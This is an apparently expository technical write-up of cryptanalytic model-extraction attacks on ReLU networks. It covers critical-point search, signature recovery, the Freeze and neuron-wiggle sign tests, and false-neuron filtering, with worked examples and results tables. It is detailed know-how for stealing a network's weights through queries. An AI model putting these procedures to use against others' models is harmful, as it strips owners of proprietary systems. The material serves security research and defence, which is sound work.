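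The extracted network's first outgoing weight is 6, twice the original's 3, but its incoming weights are half the original ones, so the two networks compute the same function.

### Telling the layers apart

In a deeper network, the search returns a mix of critical points from neurons in every layer. Carlini and colleagues run the first-layer calculation on all of them and look for signatures that repeat.

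Near a critical point of a first-layer neuron, the later layers act as a fixed affine map. This map affects only the factor $c$, which the division removes, so every critical point of that neuron gives the same signature. For a deeper neuron, the same calculation gives the direction perpendicular to its surface at that point, and this direction changes wherever the surface bends. The bent surface $f = 0$ described earlier has three pieces, with perpendicular directions $(1, 1)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so its critical points would seem to come from three unrelated neurons. The attacker keeps the signatures that occur more than once and sets the others aside.

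This works only if the search finds each first-layer neuron at least twice. If a random search is equally likely to find any of the $N$ neurons, the attacker needs well over $N \log N$ critical points. In real networks, some neurons switch in only a small part of the input space, so the search is less likely to find them.

Two critical points on the same flat piece of a deeper surface would also give a repeated signature. Liu and colleagues later showed that such repeats do occur, though Carlini and colleagues had considered them exceedingly unlikely. These repeats are one reason the attack stops at about the third layer.

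Once the attacker has recovered the whole first layer, including the signs, they can compute its output for any input and treat that output as the input of a smaller network. This peeling step also means later searches need fewer queries, because the attacker can calculate where a new line crosses the surfaces of neurons already recovered and query only the gaps between those crossings.

### Deeper rows from partial signatures

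In the first layer, the attacker can change one input and hold the others fixed. This is usually impossible in the second layer, because its inputs are the outputs of the first layer's ReLUs. The attacker can only make a small change $\delta$ to the network's input and calculate the resulting change $\Gamma\delta$ at the input of the layer under attack. The attacker computes the matrix $\Gamma$ from the layers already recovered and the activation pattern at $x^*$.

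That is enough to set up linear equations. The attacker draws random directions $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$, steps across the critical surface along $\delta_1$, and measures the jump $y_i$ in the derivative along each $\delta_i$. The neuron's incoming weights $w$ then satisfy, up to a common factor,

$$w \cdot (\Gamma\delta_i) = y_i.$$

With enough directions, least squares gives $w$. The first layer is the special case in which $\Gamma$ is the identity matrix and the directions are the unit vectors.

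The solution will be missing some weights because about half the neurons in the previous layer are inactive at any given input. An inactive neuron outputs zero before and after a small change, so its entry in $\Gamma\delta_i$ is always zero and the equations contain no information about the weight attached to it. In general, there is no critical point at which the whole previous layer is active, so the attacker combines partial signatures from several critical points.

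Suppose a neuron's true incoming weights are $(4, -2, 5, 6, 3)$. At one critical point, neurons 1, 2 and 4 of the previous layer are active, and the attacker obtains $(1, -0.5, \cdot, 1.5, \cdot)$. At another, neurons 1, 2 and 5 are active, and the attacker obtains $(-8, 4, \cdot, \cdot, -6)$, which has a different scale. In the first two positions, which both vectors contain, the second vector is $-8$ times the first. Dividing the second vector by $-8$ puts them on the same scale, and combining them gives $(1, -0.5, \cdot, 1.5, 0.75)$, with only the third weight still missing.

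The overlap also helps test whether two critical points belong to the same neuron. One shared weight is enough to compute the factor but can't show whether the points share a neuron, because some factor always fits a single pair of numbers. If several shared weights give the same factor, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Measured weights never agree exactly, so Carlini and colleagues link two partial signatures if they agree to within $10^{-5}$ in more than $\log d_0$ positions, where $d_0$ is the input dimension. They then treat each connected group of linked signatures as one neuron.

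The 2020 attack estimates the scale factor between two signatures as the median ratio of their entries at shared positions, and compares them through a third signature if that gives a smaller error. Dividing every entry by the first weight would work badly if that weight were close to zero, because its large relative error would spread to all the other entries.

Later attacks use the same procedure. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), which attacks a defended network, still searches along lines for critical points, groups the partial signatures by neuron and merges them.

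Random searching eventually fills most gaps, but some weights are visible only in small parts of the input space. To reach them, the attacker follows the neuron's critical surface:

1. From a known critical point, choose a direction that lies within the surface.
2. Calculate from the recovered layers how far one can go before an earlier neuron switches. This takes no queries. At that point the surface bends.
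3. Search around the edge of a small square centred on the bend. The edge should contain four critical points, two for each of the surfaces that cross there.
4. Keep doubling the square until a fifth critical point appears, then continue from the followed neuron's critical point on the largest square that had only four.

In the first step, Carlini and colleagues compare 1,000 random directions and take the one that comes closest to switching a neuron whose other state they still need. Picking a direction at random would also work eventually, but it would take several orders of magnitude more queries. Rounding makes the walk drift off the surface, so they also stop partway along each stretch and search for the surface again.

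Rolnick and Körding follow surfaces in much the same way, but they fit each piece to many nearby critical points. The 2020 attack gets each piece's orientation from derivatives at a single point, which probably explains much of why it needs fewer queries.

### Finding the signs

The sign test in the two-neuron example works whenever the attacker can change the value of one neuron in a layer without changing the others. To do this, the attacker needs a preimage, an input that produces chosen values at the layer. In the first layer, finding a preimage means solving $d_1$ equations in $d_0$ unknowns, which is normally possible if the layer is no wider than the input.

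In later layers, the attacker has to work backwards through the recovered layers, and the values required at each one must be zero or positive because a ReLU can't output a negative number. A network whose layers never widen may still fail this condition. Canales-Martínez and colleagues, who call the test Freeze, say that each layer has to be about half as wide as the one before to make up for the neurons that the ReLUs switch off. The attacker can check whether the test is usable by trying to compute a preimage from the layers already recovered, which takes no queries.

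Carlini and colleagues expected almost all networks of practical interest to be expansive, meaning that at least one hidden layer has more neurons than inputs. For these networks, they fall back on exhaustive search, trying all $2^d$ possible sign assignments for a layer of $d$ neurons.

To test an assignment, they use a neuron $\eta$ in the next layer and a collection of its critical points $x_1, \dots, x_m$. For each assignment they compute the outputs $h_i$ that the layer would have at $x_i$. The value of $\eta$ is zero at all of these points, so if the signs are correct, there are weights $w \neq 0$ and a bias $b$ with

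$$w \cdot h_i + b = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If the signs are wrong and there are more points than unknowns, the equations almost never have such a solution. There is no further neuron to use for the last hidden layer, so the attacker instead checks whether a single affine map turns the $h_i$ into the network's outputs. Finding that map also recovers the output layer.

For this to work, each neuron in the layer must be active at one or more of the points $x_i$ and inactive at others. If a neuron were inactive at every $x_i$, reversing its sign would make it active at all of them, but the equations would still have a solution, in which the neuron's outgoing weight is zero. The attacker could not tell the two signs apart. Following the surface of $\eta$ supplies suitably varied points.

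The attacker must also confirm that $\eta$ belongs to the next layer and not a later one. If it is in the next layer, its surface should stay flat and then bend exactly where the recovered layers predict. The prediction does not depend on the missing signs, because reversing a neuron's sign does not change its critical points.

All assignments use the same collection, so testing another one requires more computation but no more queries. The number of queries grows linearly with the width of the layer, while the search time doubles with each added neuron. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) lists times for this search on the second hidden layer of small networks, using a laptop processor. The search took 194 seconds with 20 neurons, about $1.3 \times 10^5$ seconds (a day and a half) with 25, and about $5.4 \times 10^6$ seconds (two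 months) with 30. Recovering the signatures took less than a minute for each of these three layers. The search is infeasible for a layer of 256 neurons, and the polynomial-time methods of Canales-Martínez and colleagues have since replaced it.

### Keeping errors from growing

Estimating a derivative requires subtracting two nearly equal outputs, which cancels their shared leading digits. This limits the first layer's weights to about 20 correct bits, too few to recover the later layers. Carlini and colleagues therefore refine each layer's weights before using them to recover the next layer.

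The refinement uses the positions of critical points, which the attacker can measure much more precisely than slopes. Suppose the first estimate of a neuron in the two-neuron example was $x_1 - 0.499x_2 + 0.5$, where the correct value is $x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.5$. The estimate predicts a critical point at $(0.498, 2)$. A search along a short segment through that point finds the true one at $(0.5, 2)$. The neuron's value is zero there and at $(-0.5, 0)$, and these two conditions give the correct ratios:

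$$-0.5a_1 + b = 0, \qquad 0.5a_1 + 2a_2 + b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (a_1, a_2, b) \propto (1, -0.5, 0.5).$$

In a larger network, the attacker predicts many critical points for each neuron, corrects each prediction with a short search, and solves the resulting equations. Carlini and colleagues found that this reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$ or less.

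The main danger is that a search finds a critical point of some other neuron. Searching a shorter segment makes this less likely but misses the right neuron more often. The attack uses a length at which about half the searches find nothing, since a missing equation does less harm than a false one. It also uses a more robust fitting method in place of ordinary least squares, which a few false points can badly distort, and keeps the old weights unless the new ones are better.

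The attack may not need this refinement step at every layer. Foerster and colleagues found that they could skip it before going on to the next layer if they wanted only 32-bit precision, or run it in parallel with the next layer if they wanted 64-bit precision. In their tests, refinement took between 26% and 82% of signature recovery time on small networks, and on digit classifiers it could take up to 33 times as long as the rest of signature recovery. But Carlini and colleagues had warned that unrefined errors can make the third layer unrecoverable, so the precision an attacker needs probably depends on the network.

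### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues ran the complete attack on six architectures and compared it with the two earlier attacks that had been implemented. The weight counts in the table exclude biases. The worst-case error is an upper bound on the difference between the outputs of the copy and the target. The last column gives the largest error in any single parameter after matching the copy's neurons and their scales to the target's.

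| Network | Weights | Attack | Queries | Worst-case error | Largest parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | $2^{18.2}$ | $2^{4.5}$ | $2^{-1.7}$ |
| | | Carlini and colleagues | $2^{19.2}$ | $2^{-27.4}$ | $2^{-30.2}$ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | $2^{20.2}$ | $2^{5.1}$ | $2^{-1.8}$ |
| | | Carlini and colleagues | $2^{21.5}$ | $2^{-24.7}$ | $2^{-29.4}$ |
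| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | $2^{22}$ | $2^{-3.4}$ | $2^{-12}$ |
| | | Carlini and colleagues | $2^{16.0}$ | $2^{-38.0}$ | $2^{-36}$ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Rolnick and Körding | $2^{25}$ | failed | failed |
| | | Carlini and colleagues | $2^{17.1}$ | $2^{-38.7}$ | $2^{-37}$ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini and colleagues | $2^{17.8}$ | $2^{-23.4}$ | $2^{-27.1}$ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | $2^{18.5}$ | $2^{-40.4}$ | $2^{-39.7}$ |

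The attack on the 784-128-1 network, a digit classifier, took about three million queries, or 30 per weight, and less than an hour. For the 80-40-20-1 network, which has two hidden layers, the worst-case error was below $10^{-12}$.

On networks with one hidden layer, the 2020 attack was more precise than that of Jagielski and colleagues, but it used two to two and a half times as many queries. The outputs of their copies could be off by more than 20 on some inputs. They could still report nearly perfect agreement on test images because a badly wrong weight may never change the label of an ordinary image.

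On the 10-10-10-1 network, Rolnick and Körding's method needed 64 times as many queries as the differential attack. It failed in all ten attempts on the 10-20-20-1 network.

To bound the worst-case error, Carlini and colleagues matched the copy's neurons with the original's and calculated how much error the remaining differences could cause as they passed through the layers. For some networks the matching failed, even though the outputs agreed to within $2^{-45}$ on all but a billionth of the inputs. Carlini and colleagues suspected that ReLU networks have symmetries other than reordering and rescaling neurons, and later work on hidden symmetries confirmed this.

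The network with the most parameters in the table is the easiest kind of target. Nearly all of its 100,480 weights connect 784 inputs to one hidden layer, and the attacker controls every input directly. The deepest network in the table has three hidden layers but only 1,110 weights.

The training data may also have helped the attack. Foerster and colleagues say the 2020 experiments used networks trained on random data, although Carlini and colleagues describe their 100,000-parameter target as a digit classifier. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on 784-64-64-1 networks, recovering the second layer's signatures took 135 seconds on average after training on random data, but 496 and 4,650 seconds for two networks trained on digit images. They attribute the difference to neurons that rarely switch on in networks trained for a real task, which makes those neurons' critical points hard to find.

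Width also limited the attack, because even 20 neurons have about a million possible sign assignments. No hidden layer in the table has more than 20 neurons, except for first layers narrower than their input, where the preimage test works.

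## Finding neuron signs in polynomial time

At the 2024 EUROCRYPT conference, Canales-Martínez and colleagues presented three polynomial-time methods to replace the 2020 attack's exhaustive search for neuron signs. They find the signs in the first two hidden layers by solving a system of linear equations, provided these layers are no wider than the input. They solve another system, with different unknowns, for the last hidden layer. For the layers in between, they use a statistical test called the neuron wiggle.

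### How the attacker loses control of deeper layers

Freeze, the 2020 sign test that moves one neuron at a time, works only if the attacker has enough control over the layer's input. A small change $\delta$ to the network's input changes the layer's input by $\Gamma\delta$. The space of control is the set of all such changes $\Gamma\delta$, and its dimension is the rank of $\Gamma$, also called the number of degrees of freedom.

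Suppose the first hidden layer has two neurons, and only the first is active at some input. A small change to the input can then alter only that neuron's output, by some amount $t$. If two neurons in the second hidden layer have incoming weights $(1, 3)$ and $(2, -1)$, their values change by $t$ and $2t$. The attacker can't change one value without changing the other, so Freeze fails.

Later layers cannot restore the lost directions, because multiplying $\Gamma$ by another matrix never raises its rank. When about half the neurons in each layer are inactive, the attacker usually loses much less than half of the remaining control at each layer. In the example, if the second neuron of the second layer is inactive, the first still changes by $t$, so one degree of freedom remains. The weights of each layer mix the remaining directions before the ReLUs act, so switching off some neurons need not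 remove any of them. The number of degrees of freedom is typically the smallest number of active neurons in any earlier layer, though it can be lower.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured both quantities at 10,000 random inputs to a trained $3072\text{-}256^{(8)}\text{-}10$ network. The averages were:

| Hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active neurons (of 256) | 127 | 80 | 72 | 74 | 82 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
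| Degrees of freedom after this layer | 127 | 80 | 71 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

From the fifth hidden layer on, an attacker can therefore move the 256 neurons of a layer in only about 68 independent directions.

### Solving for all the signs at once

Where the attacker has enough control, one system of equations gives every sign in the layer. Within a linear region, a small input change $\delta_k$ changes the output by

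$$f(x + \delta_k) - f(x) = G\, I A\, \Gamma \delta_k.$$

Here $A$ contains the weights of the layer under attack, the diagonal matrix $I$ marks its active neurons, and $G$ is the combined effect of all later layers. The attacker knows neither $G$ nor $I$ and treats their product $c = GI$ as a single unknown vector. With $y_k = A\Gamma\delta_k$ and the measured output change $z_k$, the equation becomes

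$$c \cdot y_k = z_k.$$

Each entry of $c$ corresponds to one neuron, and the entry of an inactive neuron is zero. The attacker tries as many input changes as the layer has neurons and solves for $c$. The attacker knows each row of $A$ only up to a factor, but this is enough to identify the zero entries, because a different factor only rescales the matching entry of $c$.

The two-neuron network from the 2020 attack shows how the zeros give the signs:

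$$f = 3\max(2x_1 - x_2 + 1,\, 0) - 2\max(x_1 + x_2 - 2,\, 0) + 0.5.$$

Suppose the attacker has recovered the neurons as $u = x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.5$ and $v = 2 - x_1 - x_2$, so that $v$ has the wrong sign. At $(0, 0)$ the output is 3.5. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 changes $u$ by 0.1, $v$ by $-0.1$ and the output by 0.6. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 changes them by $-0.05$, $-0.1$ and $-0.3$. This gives two equations:

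$$0.1c_1 - 0.1c_2 = 0.6, \qquad -0.05c_1 - 0.1c_2 = -0.3.$$

The solution is $c_1 = 6$ and $c_2 = 0$, so the second neuron is inactive at $(0, 0)$. But $v$ is 2 there, which would make the neuron active, so the attacker reverses the sign of $v$. The first neuron is active and $u$ is positive, so the sign of $u$ is already correct.

The method fails if there are fewer degrees of freedom than neurons, because many different vectors $c$ then fit the measurements. Adding equations from other linear regions does not generally help, since $G$ and $I$ can differ there. The first hidden layer has enough degrees of freedom if it is no wider than the input. For the second, the attacker looks for an input that activates every first-layer neuron. In the network above, such an input gives 256 degrees of freedom instead of the average 127. Deeper layers usually have enough only if they narrow about as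 quickly as Freeze requires.

Another, smaller problem is that rounding turns entries that should be zero into small numbers, so the attacker has to choose a threshold below which an entry counts as zero. A fixed threshold worked for every network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues tried, but they expect zero and nonzero entries to be harder to tell apart in deeper networks.

### The neuron wiggle

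With less control, the attacker can still try to change the target neuron's pre-ReLU value much more than those of its neighbours. The wiggle does this on both sides of the neuron's critical surface. The ReLU blocks the change on the inactive side but lets it through on the active side, where it can reach the output.

1. Find a critical point $x^*$ of the target neuron. Since its signature and all earlier layers are known, this takes computation but no queries.
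2. Project the signature onto the space of control at $x^*$ and scale the result to a small length. Among the changes of that length that the attacker can cause, this one moves the target neuron the most.
3. Compute an input change $\Delta$ that produces it.
4. Query $x^*$, $x^* + \Delta$ and $x^* - \Delta$, and compare the sizes of the two output changes.
5. If the output changes more at $x^* + \Delta$, count a vote for the recovered sign. Otherwise, count a vote for the opposite sign.
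6. Repeat at other critical points of the same neuron and take the majority.

The second step works without the sign because reversing the signature only reverses the direction of the wiggle. Its size stays the same.

The wiggle must be small enough that no neuron other than the target switches. With 64-bit numbers it cannot be arbitrarily small, so the attacker also has to check that the output stays linear on each side. With these extra queries, Foerster and colleagues count five per critical point in practice instead of three.

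*Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the change at the next layer's input is always larger on the active side. Let $e_k$ be the change in neuron $k$'s value, and let neuron $j$ be the target. The squared length of the change at the next layer's input is the sum of $e_k^2$ over the active neurons. This sum has the same terms on both sides of the critical surface, except that the active side also has $e_j^2$.

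An attacker who could measure that length would need only one critical point. But the attacker sees only the final output, where the later layers have multiplied these changes by coefficients and added them up, so some of the changes can cancel.

### When a wiggle misleads

If $c_k$ is the coefficient with which neuron $k$ affects the output, the target contributes a signal $S = c_j e_j$, and the other active neurons together contribute noise $N = \sum_{k \ne j} c_k e_k$. The output changes by $S + N$ on the active side and by $-N$ on the inactive side. The vote is correct if

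$$|S + N| > |N|.$$

This always holds if the signal and the noise have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, the signal must be more than twice as large as the noise. With a signal of 3 and noise of $-1$, the output changes by 2 on the active side and by 1 on the inactive side, so the vote is correct. With noise of $-2$, the changes are 1 and 2, and the vote is wrong.

Taking a majority helps because the coefficients depend on which later neurons are active, which varies between critical points. If the noise is as likely to have the signal's sign as the opposite one, half the votes are correct regardless of its size. Votes are also correct where the noise opposes the signal but is weaker, so any such critical points raise the expected share of correct votes above half. Tang and colleagues use a standard bound to show that the majority of $s$ votes is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2\gamma^2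 s}$ if the votes are independent and each is correct with probability $1/2 + \gamma$. For 200 votes, this bound is about 2% if 60% of votes are correct on average, and about one in nine million if 70% are.

Having several outputs also helps, because the attacker can compare the lengths of the two vectors of output changes, and the coefficients are less likely to be unfavourable for all outputs at once.

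Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimated the signal's strength in random networks, where neurons have random weight vectors of length 1 and half of them are active. With full control over a layer of $n$ neurons, a wiggle of length 1 changes the target's value by 1 and each other neuron's value by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The resulting change in the layer's output has length $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$ on the target's active side and $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ on its inactive side.

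With only $d$ degrees of freedom, the target's change falls to about $\sqrt{d/n}$, while the noise stays about the same. For 68 degrees of freedom and 256 neurons, the same estimate gives lengths of about 0.88 and 0.71. The gap is much narrower but remains, whereas the system of equations has no unique solution. These figures are only a rough guide, because a trained network may not behave like a random one.

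The wiggle also found every sign in the first two hidden layers of a $100\text{-}200^{(3)}\text{-}10$ network of this random kind, including signs with nearly even votes. This network's hidden layers are twice as wide as its input. If they were much wider relative to the input, noise could still hide the signal.

Narrow layers are difficult for another reason. In a low-dimensional space, two neurons are more likely to have nearly parallel weights, so a wiggle that moves one moves the other almost as much. The noise can then be as large as the signal. Foerster and colleagues later found that the votes can stay undecided no matter how many critical points the attacker adds.

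### The last hidden layer

The neurons of the last hidden layer feed the output directly, so their coefficients are the same at every input. This is a problem for the wiggle when a neuron has a very small outgoing weight, because its signal is then weak at every critical point. But fixed coefficients also let the attacker combine equations from anywhere in the input space.

The attacker first measures the coefficients, in the same way as the slope changes that gave the signatures. At a critical point of neuron $k$, a small step $\Delta$ in both directions gives

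$$f(x^* + \Delta) - 2f(x^*) + f(x^* - \Delta) = c_k\,|e_k|,$$

where $e_k$ is the change that $\Delta$ causes in the neuron's recovered value. The ReLU bends by the same amount whichever side is active, so the attacker obtains $c_k$ without knowing the neuron's sign.

Now let $v_k$ be the recovered value of neuron $k$ at some input $x$. If its sign is correct, the neuron outputs $\max(v_k, 0)$, and if its sign is reversed, it outputs $\max(-v_k, 0)$. With $s_k = 1$ for a correct sign and $s_k = 0$ for a reversed one, the network's output is

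$$f(x) = \sum_k c_k\big[s_k \max(v_k, 0) + (1 - s_k)\max(-v_k, 0)\big] + b.$$

Only the numbers $s_k$ and the output bias $b$ are unknown, and the equation is linear in them. The attacker queries random inputs, one more than the number of neurons in the layer, and solves the resulting system.

In the two-neuron network, with $u$ and $v$ as before, the measured coefficients are 6 and $-2$. The outputs at $(0, 0)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, 0)$ are 3.5, 5.5 and 0.5, which gives

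$$\begin{aligned}
3s_1 - 4s_2 + b &= 3.5,\\
9s_1 - 4(1 - s_2) + b &= 5.5,\\
9(1 - s_1) - 8s_2 + b &= 0.5.
\end{aligned}$$

The only solution is $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 0$ and $b = 0.5$. The attacker keeps the first sign and reverses the second. The coefficients and the bias also make up the output layer, so the copy is complete.

Each of these inputs may lie in a different linear region, so a shortage of degrees of freedom at any one input doesn't stop the attacker, although it does in the earlier system of equations.

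### What the methods cost

The table gives the costs that Canales-Martínez and colleagues derive for a layer of $d_i$ neurons. Here $s$ is the number of critical points per neuron, and $d$ is the larger of the input dimension and the layer width. The query counts exclude the linearity checks.

| Method | Queries | Queries for 256 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| System of equations | $d_i + 1$ | 257 | $O(d_i^3)$ |
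| Neuron wiggle | $3sd_i$ | 153,600 (with $s = 200$) | $O(sd_id^3)$ |
| Last hidden layer | $4d_i + 1$ | 1,025 | $O(d_id^3)$ |

On a random 784-128-1 network, where the single hidden layer is both the first and the last, the system-of-equations method took about 7 seconds and the last-hidden-layer method took about 19. The second method is slower mainly because it has to find critical points.

The cubic terms are upper limits and can overstate how fast the running time grows at practical sizes. On random networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, increasing the number of inputs twelvefold, from 256 to 3,072, only about tripled the wiggle's time per neuron, from 37 seconds to 114.

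### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The main test was on the $3072\text{-}256^{(8)}\text{-}10$ network, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network has about 1.25 million parameters and classifies 52% of test images correctly. That is normal for a plain fully connected network on this task, though the best image classifiers had reached 99.5%.

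They used the system of equations for the first two hidden layers, which took about 16 seconds per layer, and the last-hidden-layer method for the eighth, which took about 189 seconds. For the five layers in between, they ran the wiggle at 200 critical points per neuron, which took 234 seconds per neuron on average. More than half of that time went to finding critical points. Finding them took about 10 seconds per neuron on a random network of the same size, but in the trained network the attacker had less control and some neurons were almost always inactive.

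The reported time of 32 minutes on a 256-core computer is a projection for eight layers at about four minutes each, assuming that each core handles one neuron. Processing the neurons of the five middle layers one at a time would take about three and a half days. Both times are far shorter than a search over $2^{256}$ sign assignments for each layer would take.

For comparison, they also ran the wiggle on all eight hidden layers. It got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong: one in the first layer, two in the second, three in the seventh and four in the eighth. Many neurons in the seventh layer had unanimous or nearly unanimous votes, but the three errors there came from splits of 108 to 92, 105 to 95 and 113 to 87. All ten errors were in the least confident tenth of their layers' decisions, so an attacker would know which neurons to check again.

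Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected that using more critical points would correct these errors, but for some networks it did not. Liu and colleagues later combined the wiggle with the system of equations to determine the uncertain signs.

Foerster and colleagues found that even one wrong sign makes signature recovery fail in the following layers. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, reversing one sign in the second layer reduced test accuracy to about 95% of the original model's, and reversing five reduced it to between 55% and 68%.

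The experiment recovered only the neurons' signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the signature of every neuron in the target layer and knew all earlier layers in full. They did not run the 2020 signature recovery on this network, and it would probably have failed, since Liu and colleagues report that it had never worked beyond the third hidden layer.

In Schneier on Security's *Model Extraction from Neural Networks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the work "much more theoretical than practical", though really interesting. That fairly describes the attack as a whole, but the sign problem had become much easier. When Foerster and colleagues ran signature and sign recovery together, using their faster version of the wiggle, finding the signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time on larger models, and recovering the signatures took nearly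 all the rest.

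## Extracting eight-layer networks from start to finish

Polynomial-time sign recovery did not by itself make deep networks extractable, because the 2020 method for recovering signatures fails after about the third hidden layer. Foerster and colleagues observed this failure on a $784\text{-}16^{(8)}\text{-}1$ digit classifier. Even when given all earlier layers, the method had found only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth hidden layer when they stopped it after 36 hours, and none in the eighth layer in the same time.

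Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two errors in the method itself, which more computing time would not have fixed. In deep layers, the method computes wrong signatures for real neurons, and it also accepts neurons that do not exist. After correcting both errors, they ran the first end-to-end polynomial-time attack on networks with eight hidden layers. The attack went from queries to a finished copy without being given the true weights at any step. Each hidden layer had only eight neurons.

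### When there are too few equations

The linear equations that give a neuron's signature have one unknown for each active neuron in the previous layer, but the attacker can obtain only as many independent equations as there are degrees of freedom. If two neurons are active in the first layer and three in the second, a third-layer neuron has three weights to solve for but at most two independent equations. Least squares still returns a solution, but it is almost certainly wrong because infinitely many others fit the measurements equally well.

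This shortage of equations, called rank deficiency, gets worse with depth because a single nearly inactive layer is enough to cause it. Suppose each layer independently has an 80% chance of having enough active neurons. An attack on the fourth hidden layer needs enough active neurons in both layers before the third, which has a 64% chance of happening. An attack on the eighth needs enough in all six layers before the seventh, which has a 26% chance. The chance can be much lower in real networks. In a $784\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}1$ digit classifier, Liu and colleagues found that only about 6% of the critical points in the fourth layer gave a unique solution, and fewer did in deeper layers.

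Their remedy is to keep the whole set of solutions at each critical point and intersect it with the set from another critical point of the same neuron. Take a neuron with true weights $(2, -1, 3, 1)$ from four active neurons, and suppose the attacker has only three independent equations at each of two critical points. The equations at the first point leave one number $\mu$ free, and those at the second, where the scale happens to be twice as large, leave one number $\nu$ free:

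$$(\mu,\; -1,\; 1 + \mu,\; 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (4,\; \nu,\; 6,\; 4 + \nu).$$

If both describe the same neuron, the first vector equals the second times some factor $\lambda$. The first and third entries give $\mu = 4\lambda$ and $1 + \mu = 6\lambda$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\mu = 2$. The second entry then gives $\nu = -2$. The fourth entry, not used so far, provides a check, and $1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 2)$ holds. The weights are $(2, -1, 3, 1)$, up to a factor. If the second point had belonged to a different neuron, the fourth equation would almost certainly have failed.

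The check works only if there are more equations than unknowns. With $k$ undetermined directions at one point and $m$ at the other, the number of previous-layer neurons active at both points must exceed $1 + k + m$, as in the example, where 4 exceeds 3. On the $784\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}1$ network, pairwise intersections made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable. Intersecting three sets at a time would make more points usable but slow the attack considerably.

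### False neurons

The 2020 attack assumes that critical points from deeper layers never have matching signatures, so it assigns any group of more than two matching points to the layer under attack. However, two points from a deeper layer can match if the neurons between that layer and the one under attack have the same activation pattern at both points, because the layers in between then act as the same fixed matrix.

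Suppose the layer under attack has two neurons with incoming weights $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and a neuron in the next layer has weights 1 and 2 from them. Wherever both are active, the deeper neuron depends on the recovered layers through

$$1 \cdot (3, 1) + 2 \cdot (-1, 2) = (1, 5).$$

In that part of the input space, every critical point of the deeper neuron gives the signature $(1, 5)$. These points form a consistent group, so the attacker adds a neuron that the real layer does not have.

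Liu and colleagues remove such false neurons in two stages. They first test individual critical points. The surface of a neuron in the target layer bends only where it meets the surfaces of neurons the attacker has already recovered. The attacker computes 100 places where these surfaces should meet and queries the target network to check that the tested surface passes through each one. If it misses even one, it has bent at an unrecovered neuron, so the point comes from a deeper layer. A point that passes may still come from a deeper layer, because its neuron's surface may not have bent within the area tested. The 2020 attack contained a version of this test but used it only while following surfaces.

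After the intersections, they test whole groups of points:

- They discard groups smaller than a tenth of the largest group, since only points with the same activation pattern can form a false neuron.
- For each remaining group, they count how many points already known to be deeper match it, and divide by the group's size. They discard the group if this ratio exceeds 0.1 in networks of width 8, or 0.2 in networks of width 16.
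- If the ratio is lower but not zero, they still discard a group that lacks at least half of its weights.

These thresholds came from experiments on the networks being attacked, and an attacker facing an unfamiliar network might have to adjust them without knowing the right answer. The tests can also reject a real neuron when its correct weights are recovered from critical points in the wrong layer. In the example, wherever only the first neuron is active, the deeper neuron's critical points give $(3, 1)$, which is exactly the first neuron's signature. Liu and colleagues encountered two such neurons and added a check for them.

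False neurons are much less of a problem in wide layers, because many neurons cut the input space into small regions and deeper points rarely share a pattern. In the fourth layer of a $784\text{-}256^{(16)}\text{-}1$ network, 100,000 critical points produced 189 groups of more than two points. Only three groups were false, and each had at most four points, while 157 groups had at least 20.

Wide networks are difficult because the computation needed to intersect solution sets grows at least with the square of the number of points. Only about 12% of the points in this experiment came from the target layer. Liu and colleagues found a way to filter out some of the others without further queries. A weight computed from a deeper neuron is a sum over many paths through the network, so the weights in that neuron's signature tend to vary more. Discarding the signatures with the highest variance raised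 the target layer's share to as much as 26.5%. They calculated that this would make the intersections about five times faster for the same number of useful points, but hardware limits prevented them from measuring the gain.

### Signs without exhaustive search

The sign methods also needed improvement. On the $784\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}1$ network, the neuron wiggle alone got 12 of the 56 signs wrong in layers two to eight, even when all earlier weights were correct. Foerster and colleagues had recommended exhaustively searching the signs of all neurons whose vote was not clear enough. This is easy with three to five such neurons in a layer of eight, but the attack no longer runs in polynomial time.

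Liu and colleagues instead complete the system of equations using the signs that the wiggle has determined with high confidence. In this system, every inactive neuron has a coefficient of zero. Suppose the layer has eight neurons and the attacker has five independent equations at some input. If the wiggle has clearly settled the signs of three neurons that are inactive there, the attacker sets their coefficients to zero. The attacker can then solve the five equations for the five remaining unknowns, which reveal the signs that were still in doubt. To find a suitable input, the attacker runs random inputs through the layers already recovered, which takes no queries.

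They also obtained more equations by combining those from different linear regions. This works as long as only neurons in earlier layers switch between the regions, because the coefficients depend only on the activation pattern in the target layer and the layers after it. The attacker follows a random line, finds the longest stretch that crosses only surfaces of earlier neurons, and explores in random directions from its midpoint. Each new region can add independent equations. In layers four, five and eight of the $784\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}1$ network, this gave enough equations to determine every sign without votes. The combined method found all 56 signs in layers two to eight.

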